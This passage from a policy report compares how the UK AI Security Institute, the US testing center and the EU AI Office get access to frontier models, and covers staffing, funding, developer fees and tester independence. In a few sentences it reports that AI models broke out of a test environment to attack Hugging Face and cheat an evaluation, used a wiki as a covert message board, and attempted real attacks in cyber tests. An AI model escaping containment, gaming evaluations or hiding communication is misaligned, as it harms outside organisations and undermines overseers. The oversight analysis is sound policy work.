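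The developer calls the attack unrealistic. The clearinghouse could send a second accredited firm to repeat it, which would take perhaps a week and leave 11 days for repairs. If the second firm agreed with the first, the developer would not get a certificate. It could still release the model on day 30 unless Congress had added a licensing requirement or a power to block the release. But a bank might refuse to buy an uncertified model, an insurer might raise its price, and the developer would lose any protection in court that came with the certificate. These pressures are real, but they work through lawful customers, and people who want to break into company networks won't care whether the model is certified.

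A compulsory system could fine a developer that refused the auditor access on day one. Under the opt-in system that Garcia and Siegel Singh propose, the only consequence would be that the developer had no audit to show.

Under the September accord, the developer's own auditor would take the finding to the board's independent committee. A determined committee could persuade the company to hold the release on day 13, faster than almost any government could act. But the committee could also accept the developer's objection, and then officials and the companies at risk might never hear about the dispute.

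If the government took no larger role, the developer would decide for itself and the courts would deal with the consequences. A company that lost its network to an attacker in the spring would have to show that the attacker had used this model and that better safeguards would have prevented the attack. The finding from day 12 would be its best evidence, but without an outside test, that finding might not exist.

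## Do legal powers get testers better access than voluntary agreements?

Every proposal for the institutes depends on testers getting access to models. Supporters of voluntary agreements think trust gets testers more access than a legal demand would, while supporters of compulsory access expect trust to fail when it matters most. Each side can now cite an example, because AISI has relied on agreements for three years and the European Union's AI Office has had legal powers over developers since August 2026.

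### Voluntary access since 2024

AISI's early access was patchy. In May 2024, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence* raised concern about suggestions that the institute could not get some developers' models before release. The MPs thought access mattered because nobody can fully follow how a model reaches its answers, which makes testing those answers more important. They wanted the next government to name the developers that had refused and report their reasons.

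The committee said refusing access broke the agreement made at Bletchley, although the companies had made no firm promise there. Its evidence was also thin, since it relied on "suggestions" and named no company.

Access improved within months, without a new law. By the end of 2024, AISI had tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. It ran both tests jointly with the US center, which had just signed agreements with the same two developers. US support may therefore have helped AISI get access. Since then, AISI's access has varied a good deal from model to model.

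| Model or safeguards | AISI's time before release | Depth and limits |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's biological safeguards, 2025 | May to August, with roughly weekly meetings | Models without safeguards, prototypes, internal policy guidance |
| GPT-5.5, 2026 | Some | Could not verify the final version's safeguards |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | A shortened period | Interim results only |
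| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Tested in the week of release | Cyber safeguards off in AISI's published tests |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | None | Available only to US organisations |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, September 2026 | Reportedly none | White House request to withhold new models |

When AISI gets a model, it often gets deep access. The version of Mythos 5 that targeted real developers in AISI's cyber tests had no safety filters, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Few companies would give that version of their most capable hacking model to a tester they didn't trust, so this is good evidence for the argument that trust gets testers more access.

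AISI has had more trouble getting enough testing time than getting access to models. Its full sequence of tests takes more than a month, and a shorter period probably means dropping the deepest studies first. A legal right to a minimum testing period might therefore help AISI more than a right to access alone, at least with developers that already cooperate.

### The interruption of September and October 2026

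On 1 September, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, a model with relaxed safeguards, for approved partners only. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reported that AISI did not get the model, and the news prompted fears of a "protectionist" trend among American developers. According to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026), Anthropic had never before released a model without submitting it to the institute. For more than three weeks, no one outside government knew why AISI's access had begun to fail.

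Anthropic said in its announcement that it was working with the US government to widen access to partners at home and abroad. The Cabinet Office said that AISI continued to work closely with Anthropic, but did not address the model AISI lacked. AISI had not lost all access to new models, since it tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that same week.

On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and Burnham met President Trump at the United Nations. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that a British official confirmed the Politico report to Bloomberg the next day. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly,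 2026) reported that AISI would not get to test the new models.

A senior administration official told Politico that the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models, and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". The aim is reasonable, because a model that finds software flaws is most dangerous to organisations that haven't yet used it to check their own systems. RUSI notes that the June executive order already gave the US government an exclusive first look. But keeping a model from a friendly government's testers probably didn't make American networks much safer. AISI also tested Astra in the week of its release, which seems inconsistent with the policy unless US agencies had already finished with that model.

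The White House reversed its ban on British testing of AI models on 11 October, The Telegraph reported. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, credits behind-the-scenes lobbying by Narayan and says the change covered unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic had not responded to a request for comment when The Straits Times published *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

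Cavanaugh and Camilleri's count of 17 days matches the gap between the two newspaper reports. The interruption was longer for Anthropic's strongest model, Mythos 5.1, which launched 40 days before the reversal. AISI can still examine Opus 5.5, Sol and Luna, but it has permanently lost the chance to find flaws in them before they went on sale.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri rightly conclude that the companies' goodwill is "no longer certain", but there is little sign that either company had fallen out with AISI. They need Washington's goodwill far more than Britain's. In June the US government had blocked foreign access to Anthropic's latest models, part of an approach that Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called "proactive but volatile". After that, a company would have been reckless to ignore even a polite request from Washington.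 Even a developer that wants more oversight can't always be relied on to provide it. Amodei was publicly urging governments to "pace the frontier" in the same month that his company kept a model from a government tester.

The reversal allows companies to share their models with Britain's AISI again but does not require them to. The White House could also repeat its request before the next launch.

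### Whether a British law would have helped

A law would probably have helped with some of these models and done nothing for the most important one.

If Parliament had already required developers to give AISI any frontier model before selling it in Britain, Anthropic and OpenAI could have told the White House that they had a legal duty to share Opus 5.5, Sol and Luna. Alternatively, they could have launched those models later in Britain than in America. Either outcome would have been better for AISI than what happened.

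Mythos 5.1 is different because Anthropic offered it only to American organisations, so a duty that applies to models sold in Britain wouldn't cover it. The clause that ministers added to the cyber bill in October may have the same gap, since it applies to developers through their British customers. Parliament could close the gap by covering every frontier model made by any company that does business in Britain. But Britain would then be demanding access to a model that the US government had deliberately kept in the United States, and the US government would be much more likely to respond with a formal ban.

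Enforcement would also have been slow. Narayan got the request withdrawn within 17 days of the first report, and a fine with a right of appeal would have taken longer. The law would therefore have been useful mainly because it gave companies an excuse to refuse at the start.

The EU provides some direct evidence, because it had legal powers of this kind throughout September. On 10 September, Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026) reported that Mythos 5.1 remained closed to the EU too.

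### What the EU can demand

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises general-purpose AI models under the AI Act, a 2024 EU law. The strictest duties fall on developers whose models pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses such a risk. These developers must test their models, reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft, and report serious incidents "without undue delay". The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026.

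Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, traces the Commission's powers to four articles of the Act:

1. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand documents and information from a developer.
2. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model, or have outside experts do so, and can demand access for that purpose.
3. Under Article 93, it can require the developer to comply with its duties or reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model in the EU, withdraw it or recall it.
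4. Under Article 101, it can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The €15 million figure applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million, so the percentage applies to large developers. The fines apply to misleading answers and refusals to give access, as well as breaches of the main duties. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems to 2027 and 2028, but Cornelißen notes that the powers over general-purpose models started on time.

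On paper, this is deeper access than AISI has ever had a right to. Article 92 covers access through a company's ordinary interface or by other technical means, including source code, and would probably extend to a model version without safeguards. But the Office must first consult a board of national representatives. It must also either have found the developer's documents insufficient for checking compliance or be investigating a systemic risk at EU level, for example after a warning from the Act's scientific panel.

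It is less clear whether the Office can evaluate a model before release. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) describes the powers as covering models before release. However, the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. A developer with an unreleased model could argue that the Office has to wait for the launch. The Office could answer that a duty to assess and reduce risks makes little sense if it begins only at launch. No court has yet decided between these readings. The decision matters because an evaluation power that starts at launch cannot replace what AISI does.

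In the example release, the Office would have strong powers but little time to use them. It could demand the developer's safety documents on day one. If the answers were poor, it could consult the board, open an evaluation and ask for the model, and the developer would risk a large fine by refusing. If testers managed to produce a finding by day 12, the Office would normally begin a structured dialogue in which the developer could offer commitments, which the Commission could then make binding. A restriction could follow if the talks failed. An agency doing all this for the first time would struggle to finish within 30 days, although the threat of a restriction might persuade the developer to repair the safeguards sooner.

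### What the AI Office has done with its powers

On 24 August the Office sent developers its first formal requests, each titled "Simple request for information". Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers before the Office, describes the Office's approach until then as very cooperative.

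Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, explained the safety questions to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission wanted to know:

- how companies stop people, or AI systems, from stealing a model
- how much access they give to outside evaluators
- what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations
- how they monitor a model's use after release

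The Commission sent a separate set of requests about copyright to more than 30 companies. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send a second one, and ignoring that one too can lead to a fine.

Not every developer received the August safety questions. Virkkunen said the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some developers, and Cornelißen reports that the questions went mainly to the others. At that stage, the EU seems to have treated the best-known American developers much as Britain does, by asking informally first.

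The Commission became more forceful as incidents accumulated. In early September it confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about agents that used an Austrian wiki as a message board. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, would not say when the report had arrived. The timing matters because OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known about the problem for weeks before confirming it in public. On 11 September Regnier told reporters that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models".

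Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the Office had also sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic by mid-October. The requests concerned OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face and the break-ins by Anthropic's models during cyber tests, both of which happened that summer. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the Office judged the documents insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers such incidents at all, perhaps because they happened during testing, which the Act partly excludes.

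The EU has a real advantage over AISI because it can back a second request for information with the threat of a fine. A British official who thinks a company's documents lack detail can only ask again. Britain also has no equivalent of the EU requirement that companies report serious incidents, although ministers are considering one. As far as is publicly known, the EU's AI Office has so far demanded only documents and has not used Article 92 to obtain a model.

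Its size may be one reason. The unit responsible for using the new powers had 36 people when those powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), while AISI has over a hundred technical experts. The EU unit also has to read what developers send and prepare decisions that could survive a court challenge, so probably fewer than 36 people test models. The Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser for testing and evaluation, and can bring in independent experts. It has also opened a channel for whistleblowers, whose reports could help it decide what to ask for.

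### Who saw the models first

The EU gained access to two frontier models in September by negotiating. The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) reports that ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency, gained access to Mythos 5 after talks between Brussels and Anthropic, and was testing it by 10 September. BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the talks lasted five months. Anthropic had promised the access three months earlier, Nieuws.nl reported.

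AISI was well ahead of ENISA. It had tested Mythos 5 for a shortened period before the June launch. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (AI Security Institute, 2026) describes the cyber tests AISI was running by July, in which the model attempted a real supply-chain attack. ENISA also had access to GPT-6 Astra by 10 September, about a week after its release, but AISI had tested it during the week of release.

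AISI's access seems to have been deeper than ENISA's, as well as earlier. ENISA has been testing how well Mythos 5 finds weaknesses in software, which is close to what an approved corporate customer would do with it. AISI ran the model without its safety filters to find out what it would do for a hacker.

Two models went to both AISI and the EU, and AISI, which has no legal powers, received each of them first. Neither had Mythos 5.1 by 10 September. There is no known case of the EU getting access to a frontier model before AISI.

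This is weak evidence, because it covers only two or three models and the two sides differ in many ways besides the law. AISI opened in 2023, built up its staff early and spent years working with the companies' engineers. ENISA is a different body from the AI Office and has no power to demand models under the AI Act. The US export ban also held up foreign access to Mythos 5 for part of the summer, and Constantin reports that it took weeks of negotiations to lift. The US government therefore caused some of the EU's wait, and that part of the delay is little evidence about European law.

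Timing further complicates the comparison. Anthropic promised the EU access in June, before the AI Office could fine anyone, and delivered it about five and a half weeks after the powers took effect. The powers may have sped up delivery, but the end of the American ban and routine negotiations over security could also explain the dates. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) stressed the delay in its headline, but we can't tell from the delay how long the EU would have waited without a law.

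A legal power is not enough to get a tester early access, because the EU had one in September and still did not see Mythos 5.1. It is not necessary either, since AISI had early access for most of two years without one. The most important question for British ministers is whether a power would help a tester that already has AISI's skills and contacts, and no country has tried that. The closest test would be if the AI Office used Article 92 to demand a model that a developer wanted to withhold.

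The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the EU because its powers were made for another purpose. AISI mainly wants access to models before release so that it can find flaws. The AI Office has the narrower job of checking whether companies obey the law, and for that a truthful answer about who can steal a model may be more useful than a week with the model itself. In four months, the EU has told developers that what they had volunteered was inadequate and formally demanded more, which AISI has no power to do.

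### What a right of access misses

Even a perfect right to see models before release would leave several dangers outside the testers' reach.

Internal deployment is probably the largest gap in testers' legal access. A developer can use a model internally for months before planning a launch, and a duty tied to release doesn't apply during that time. OpenAI's models broke out of the company's test environment and attacked Hugging Face in order to cheat on an evaluation. A check tied to public release can't prevent an attack that starts inside the company before then. To cover this period, a government would need a duty triggered by a model's abilities or by the start of its internal use, as the SAFE AI draft proposes in the United States.

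Limited releases are a newer gap in legal powers. Mythos 5.1 was in use outside Anthropic from 1 September, but it never went on general sale. If the most dangerous models increasingly go only to short lists of approved partners, laws that refer to release or the market may apply late or not at all. These partners also tend to be organisations where a model would cause the most trouble if it misbehaved, such as power companies and security firms.

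The model that testers examine may also differ from the one that people use. AISI could not verify the final safeguards of GPT-5.5, and a developer can change safeguards again after launch. A one-off right of access lets testers examine the model only as it is at that time. To know whether a fix still works, they would need a continuing right of access that covers significant updates.

Access powers add little for models with downloadable weights, because anyone can test those once they are public. The EU's powers extend to open-weight models with systemic risk, but a recall can't retrieve copies people have already saved. In the AI Security Institute's cyber tests, the best open models are only months behind closed ones, so early access to a closed model also helps testers forecast what anyone will be able to download later in the year.

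Finally, a model can be stolen even if its developer never releases it. According to Butcher, Geoffrey Irving, formerly AISI's chief scientist, said in October that AI companies' defences could not keep a hostile state from taking their models. Whoever stole the weights could remove the safeguards that AISI had spent weeks trying to break. Testers learn almost nothing about how well a company guards a model by running it. For that they need documents, inspections of the buildings and computers, and staff who can speak freely. The EU's August questions about theft were a start on getting the documents.

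## Could an enlarged institute or a new body find the staff?

Every kind of testing, including inspecting how a company guards its models, takes people who know what to look for. Such people are scarce, and most work for the AI companies. All the proposals would increase demand for them, whether the new jobs were at AISI, a regulator, the National Security Agency or a private auditor.

### What the two institutes have now

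The US center gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press report that ABC News carried in November. That ratio fits the British figures. In October 2025, DSIT (2025) planned to give AISI £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30, or about $80 million at the exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Transformer gives a lower ratio, almost six to one, because it includes the extra money that took the center's resources to about $15 million.

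The British plan for £60 million was a small cut from the £66 million AISI had in 2025/26. DSIT said the money was to maintain current operations, but a flat sum buys less each year as salaries rise.

The autumn 2026 Budget changed that. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for AISI's testing, research and technical standards, but did not state which years it covers. If the money is spread over the three financial years from April 2027, it would add £40 million a year and take AISI's annual budget to £100 million. Spending it all in one year would triple the budget for that year only, which would be a poor basis for hiring permanent staff.

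AISI's headcount comes from the AI Security Institute's June 2026 job advert, *Director AISI*. The center's total is inferred from Transformer's July estimate that AISI had more than three times as many staff.

| | AISI | US center |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | £60 million planned for 2026/27, about $80 million (DSIT, October 2025) | Up to $10 million for fiscal 2026 (Roll Call, June 2026); about $15 million with part of a government loan |
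| New money | £120 million, years not stated (HM Treasury, October 2026) | $20 million a year for 2027–2032 in a bill that has not passed |
| All staff | About 200 (AI Security Institute, June 2026) | Probably fewer than 70 (July 2026) |
| Technical staff | Over 100 (AI Security Institute, June 2026) | No public figure |
| Computing budget | No separate figure | No separate figure |

The missing computing figures matter because a long test of an AI agent can use a lot of computing power. Two institutes with the same number of testers could differ greatly in how many such tests they can run.

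### How AISI hires

The law normally requires the British civil service to hire on merit through fair and open competition. The Civil Service Commission, which regulates this hiring, says in *Exceptions to recruitment on merit* that the service "simply struggles to recruit" in fields such as AI. In 2024, AISI told the Commission that the people it wanted usually started work about a week after applying.

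AISI and the Civil Service Commission worked out a faster way to hire, described in the Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). The Commission approved in advance a class of posts that AISI could fill without open competition if the role and the hiring process stayed within agreed limits. Candidates still had several technical and behavioural interviews. The Commission began with a small number of posts, watched how AISI used them, and then allowed more. It has since offered the same arrangement to other organisations.

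These appointments have the drawback of being temporary. Departments can approve exceptions themselves for up to two years for posts below the most senior grades, according to a Civil Service Commission letter (2024). Senior staff can be on similar terms. The Civil Service Commission's *Class Bulk Appointees April September 2025* (2025) lists AISI's head of testing as appointed for 24 months in April 2025. Secondments, in which another organisation lends an employee, also count as exceptions, even when the person won an open competition.

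AISI can pay well by government standards. In June 2026 it offered £230,000 to £240,000 for its top scientific post, according to the AI Security Institute's *Chief Research Officer*. The director, an equal co-leader, would get £100,000 to £162,500. The director general in charge of AI across the whole department could earn at most £174,000, according to Civil Service World's *DSIT offers £174k for AI and emerging tech DG*. The premium is for technical skill and doesn't extend to everyone. The AI Security Institute's *Strategy lead* advertised a policy job at £54,415.

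The chief research officer's salary is worth roughly $310,000 to $320,000. Frontier companies in San Francisco commonly advertise that much or more for experienced researchers who manage nobody, and add shares that may be worth more than the salary. AISI contributes a generous amount to employees' pensions, nearly 29% of salary, but that matters less to a researcher who expects to leave in two years.

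Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with attracting top technical people anyway. Adam Beaumont, then its director, described them as people who had "answered the call" (Beaumont (2025), in *Our 2025 year in review*). Early access to unreleased models probably attracts them too. If so, another interruption like September's would hurt recruitment as well as testing.

Nationality rules also limit who can be hired. The ordinary rules allow British, Irish and Commonwealth citizens and many Europeans, but not Americans, who make up much of the field. AISI offered another route to candidates for chief research officer who didn't qualify, but warned that it could delay their start.

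AISI expects a new director to stay three years and a new chief research officer one, but neither is bound to do so. Its recent directors have not stayed long. Ollie Ilott left in August 2025 to run AI policy for the department, Beaumont arrived a few months before December 2025, and AISI was advertising the job again by June 2026.

### Hiring and turnover at the US center

Ordinary federal salaries stop at just under $200,000. Obernolte's bill would let the center pay 15 experts up to about $290,000, the vice president's official salary. The center could then compete for a few specialists, though they would still earn less than AISI's chief research officer.

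Turnover may be a worse problem for the center than pay. The White House removed Collin Burns within days in April 2026, and his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). That left the center without a permanent head (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Arvind Raman, who already runs NIST, became acting director and was still doing both jobs in November, according to the Associated Press. Other staff have left as well.

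The center may also get less time from its remaining senior staff. In October the administration planned to move three senior officials from the center to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had reportedly invited both men to help manage the center. Three senior people are a lot for an organisation with fewer than 70 staff. Some people told the Associated Press that working closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. That is possible, but no extra money has arrived.

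A researcher who leaves a frontier company for the center gives up shares, takes a large pay cut, and risks losing the new job within a week. A higher salary makes up for only some of that. A fixed term for the director would cost almost nothing and might help recruitment more than several million dollars would.

### What the proposed money would buy

Running an institute like AISI costs roughly £600,000 (about $800,000) per technical employee, based on AISI's spending of £60 million and its technical staff of about 100. That covers the employee's salary and computing, plus a share of AISI's research grants and of its policy, operations and security staff, who are about as numerous as the technical staff.

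The table shows how many technical staff the sums discussed in Congress would fund at that cost per person, and at a lower and a higher cost. The figures are rounded down.

| Annual funding | At $500,000 each | At $800,000 each | At $1.2 million each |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million (2026 appropriation) | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| $20 million (Obernolte's bill) | 40 | 25 | 16 |
| $100 million (his withdrawn amendment) | 200 | 125 | 83 |

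The $20 million is only about $5 million more than the center already had to spend in 2026, though it looks like a doubling. The increase would pay for six more technical staff at $800,000 each, and the bill would hold the $20 million flat until 2032.

If the center has about 65 people on $15 million, it spends around $230,000 per person, against roughly $400,000 at AISI. It may buy less computing, or other parts of government may cover some of its costs. At the center's current spending per person, $20 million would support close to 90 staff of all kinds, but probably not many long, expensive agent tests.

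With $100 million, the center would be better funded than AISI was before the autumn Budget, but it would find it hard to spend the money well. AISI took three years to build up its technical staff, even with special hiring rules. At the same pace, the center would need about three years to fill 125 technical posts. At most 15 of those people could receive the higher pay, unless Congress lifted the cap that Obernolte tried to remove.

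The center could absorb a budget that rose in steps, perhaps from $30 million to $100 million over four years, more easily than either figure in the debate. Computing is the exception, because the center could buy more of it straight away.

An extra £40 million a year would pay for about 66 more technical staff at AISI's current average cost. As AI agents take over more of the routine testing, each tester can run more tests and will use more computing to do so. AISI may therefore do better to hire fewer people than that and spend more of the money on computing.

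### New recruits or AISI's own staff

A new British regulator would have to compete for staff with two other bodies that ministers have just funded. The same Budget set aside £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to detect and respond to AI systems operating outside their intended controls, according to *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026). Another £70 million will create a centre that uses AI to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure. Both need people who understand AI agents and hacking, and many of the people in government with those skills work at AISI. The agentic unit's job is so similar to AISI's work on loss of control that some staff could move there with little retraining.

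How many staff a regulator would take from AISI depends on whether it runs its own tests. If it relied on AISI for testing, most of its staff would be lawyers, investigators and case managers, whom it could recruit from other regulators. It would still need perhaps ten technical people who could read AISI's results critically and question a developer's engineers. If all ten came from AISI, AISI would lose up to a tenth of its technical staff, which would weaken it but wouldn't stop its testing. A regulator that ran its own tests would need several times as many technical people.

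Parliament often lets independent regulators set salaries outside the civil service scales, so a new regulator could outbid AISI, which it would depend on, and worsen the drain of staff. Ministers could avoid this by applying the same pay rules to technical staff at both bodies, or by having AISI lend staff to the regulator for a year or two. ControlAI's plan to turn AISI itself into the regulator would avoid competition between two public bodies, but some researchers joined to do science and may not want to prepare evidence for an appeal.

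Outside auditors don't solve the shortage either, because they recruit the same people and can usually pay more than a government can. The six American companies that want auditors in place by the end of December have added to demand just as Britain is trying to hire.

The supply of qualified staff can grow in the longer run. The Treasury's package includes an AI centre in Manchester to develop talent, and researchers who leave AISI for an auditor or a company's safety team still do useful work, but neither does much to help staff a regulator that has to open next year.

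### How long new bodies take to start

The existing institutes took about a year to begin serious joint testing. In January 2024, two months after it opened, AISI was still advertising for research scientists, software engineers and a chief information security officer, according to a notice on Wired-Gov. The US center signed its first agreements with developers about ten months after the executive order that led to the center's creation.

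Bodies with legal powers have generally taken longer. The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024, and the AI Office sent its first formal requests two years later. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, already had staff, offices and years of preparation when Parliament passed the Online Safety Act in October 2023, but the first main safety duties took effect only in March 2025. Britain's Digital Markets Unit, which oversees the largest technology companies, opened in April 2021 and waited until January 2025 for its powers because Parliament had not passed the necessary law.

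Some of this delay was deliberate, since companies need time to prepare for new duties. But a regulator also has to consult on its rules, and its first decisions have to hold up if challenged in court. The 18 months in the SAFE AI draft therefore look realistic.

AISI's hiring method would work badly for a new regulator with such a long start-up period. A specialist hired at the beginning on a two-year exception would have six months left when the main rules took effect. The regulator would need permanent posts for at least its senior technical staff, or its first experts might leave when the first disputed case arrived.

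Even a regulator that relied on AISI's testers would need a law and rules before it could start work. Ministers could shorten the delay by appointing its leaders and starting recruitment while Parliament debates the bill.

### Fees on developers

AI developers could pay some of the staff costs, as companies in other regulated industries already do. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority charges the financial firms it regulates and receives no general tax revenue. The US Food and Drug Administration has charged drug companies since 1992, in return for targets on how quickly it reviews new medicines. The fees let it hire more reviewers and shorten the queue, though critics worry that they also created pressure to approve drugs on time.

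The sums would be small for frontier developers. Splitting $100 million a year among five companies would cost each $20 million. The July FRONTIER Act reserved its heaviest duties for companies with more than $5 billion in revenue, and the fee would be at most 0.4% of such a company's revenue. Taxpayers could reasonably ask why they should pay to check these companies' products.

The design of the fee matters more than its size. A charge for each test would be a mistake while access is voluntary, because a developer could avoid it by withholding the model. An annual levy on every company above a certain size would remove this incentive to withhold models, but it would need a law. In the United States, Congress would also have to let the center keep the money, since fees otherwise generally go to the Treasury.

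The income would also be unreliable with about five companies paying. If one left the British market or challenged its bill in court, a regulator that relied on equal fees could lose a fifth of its budget. Public money should therefore pay for the permanent staff, and fees should cover costs that vary with the number of models.

Computing is the most obvious of those costs, and developers already give some of it away. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised up to £200 million in model credits to Britain's new AI biosecurity lab, more than the £165 million the government is spending on the whole biosecurity initiative. A company can end a gift like that when it chooses. A law could instead require each developer to provide enough computing to test its own model, so that AISI wouldn't have to pay the developer's commercial prices for those tests.

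Neither fees nor free computing would remove the pay limits on government staff. The US center could collect $100 million from developers and still be unable to pay most of its researchers more than $200,000.

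## Can a body test with companies, enforce rules on them and stay independent?

A tester has a reason to please whoever funds it, whether that is developers paying fees or a minister setting its budget. Arguments about independence often conflate two problems. Companies may tell a tester less if it can punish them, and a tester inside government may be unable to report what its superiors or the companies dislike. Denying a tester the power to fine may help with the first problem but does little for the second. Officials stopped the US center's reports even though it can't fine anyone.

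### What companies might keep from an enforcer

A legal demand works well when testers know what to ask for, such as a version of the model without safeguards. Other useful information is harder to name in advance. For example, an engineer may suspect that one filter is weak, or remember an internal experiment that went badly and that nobody wrote up. Under a voluntary agreement, the engineer can tell the testers, who can help fix the problem. If telling them could delay the launch, the engineer may keep quiet, and colleagues may start to write less down.

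Penalties can also encourage disclosure, because hiding a flaw becomes risky. Let D be what disclosing a flaw would cost the developer in delays and fines, and b the value of the testers' help in repairing it. Let q be the chance that the testers later discover that the developer hid the flaw, and F the penalty for hiding it. Disclosure pays when:

b + qF > D

Suppose disclosing a flaw would cost a company $50 million and the testers' help is worth $10 million to it, so that hiding the flaw saves $40 million. If testers discover one hidden flaw in five, the penalty has to exceed $200 million to make disclosure worthwhile. If they discover half, it has to exceed only $80 million, so more skilled testers allow smaller penalties. The EU can fine a company up to 3% of its turnover for misleading answers, or up to $300 million for a company with a turnover of $10 billion.

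Penalties for concealment work for documents and test results, but nobody can prove that an engineer kept a suspicion quiet, so no penalty will help there. The only remedy is to make disclosure less risky for developers, for example by reducing the penalties for flaws that they report and repair. A sensible law would punish concealment much more heavily than the flaw itself.

Direct evidence from developers is scarce. The Tony Blair Institute's warning against making AISI a regulator is fairly close to direct evidence, because staff of three AI companies contributed to the paper, but it is a prediction. But OpenAI has recently asked for mandatory evaluation before release, and Microsoft wants governments to be required to test frontier models. These requests suggest that the two companies don't expect mandatory testing to ruin their work with testers, though they may also expect to influence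 the rules.

Events in Washington provide the best available test. In May, NIST (2026) said that evaluators from across government could take part in the US center's tests, so developers already knew that agencies other than the center would see their models. In June, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic days after the center had apparently tested the company's model. Developers kept submitting models to the government, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Astra, but they had little choice, and the public can't tell whether their engineers became more guarded.

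OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered documents about the summer's incidents to Europe's AI Office, which found them insufficient. That fits the argument from trust, but companies tend to say little about embarrassing incidents no matter who asks. So far, the threat of punishment does not seem to have made testers lose access to models, though it may well have made companies less candid with them.

### Air accident investigators and the aviation regulator

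Writers on AI governance often point to American aviation, where the people who investigate crashes don't work for the agency that regulates airlines. Congress created the National Transportation Safety Board in 1966 and removed it from the Transportation Department in the mid-1970s. The department still contains the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft and licenses pilots. Investigators sometimes have to conclude that the FAA made a mistake, which is harder when both bodies answer to the same secretary.

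The board can subpoena records and take possession of wreckage, but it also invites the airline and the manufacturer to lend engineers to an investigation. It doesn't let their lawyers take part. It can't fine anyone, and courts can't use its conclusions in claims for damages. Companies can evidently work closely with a body that can demand their records, at least when a different body imposes the penalties.

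Pilots' safety reports provide more direct evidence on candour. When the FAA started a safety reporting scheme in 1975, pilots were wary of confessing mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. The FAA handed the scheme to NASA, which removes names before sharing the reports. The FAA also waives penalties for most unintentional violations that pilots report promptly. NASA now receives around 100,000 reports a year.

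Separation did not guarantee that anyone would act on a finding. In 1972 a cargo door blew off a DC-10 in flight, and the board recommended changes to the design. The FAA made an informal arrangement with the manufacturer instead of ordering the changes. Two years later, another DC-10 lost its cargo door near Paris and crashed, killing all 346 people on board. The transportation secretary must now answer the board's recommendations in writing within 90 days and give reasons for rejecting any of them.

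The comparison with AI fails in a few places. The board usually begins with a crash, while AISI has to persuade people about harm that hasn't happened. NASA can conceal which of hundreds of thousands of pilots filed a report, but it would be hard to conceal which of about five frontier developers did. Aviation also has a regulator to receive the investigators' findings, whereas Britain has no such regulator for frontier models and the United States largely lacks one. The precedent therefore supports keeping testers separate from a regulator, but gives little support to having testers without one.

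### The division of the Atomic Energy Commission

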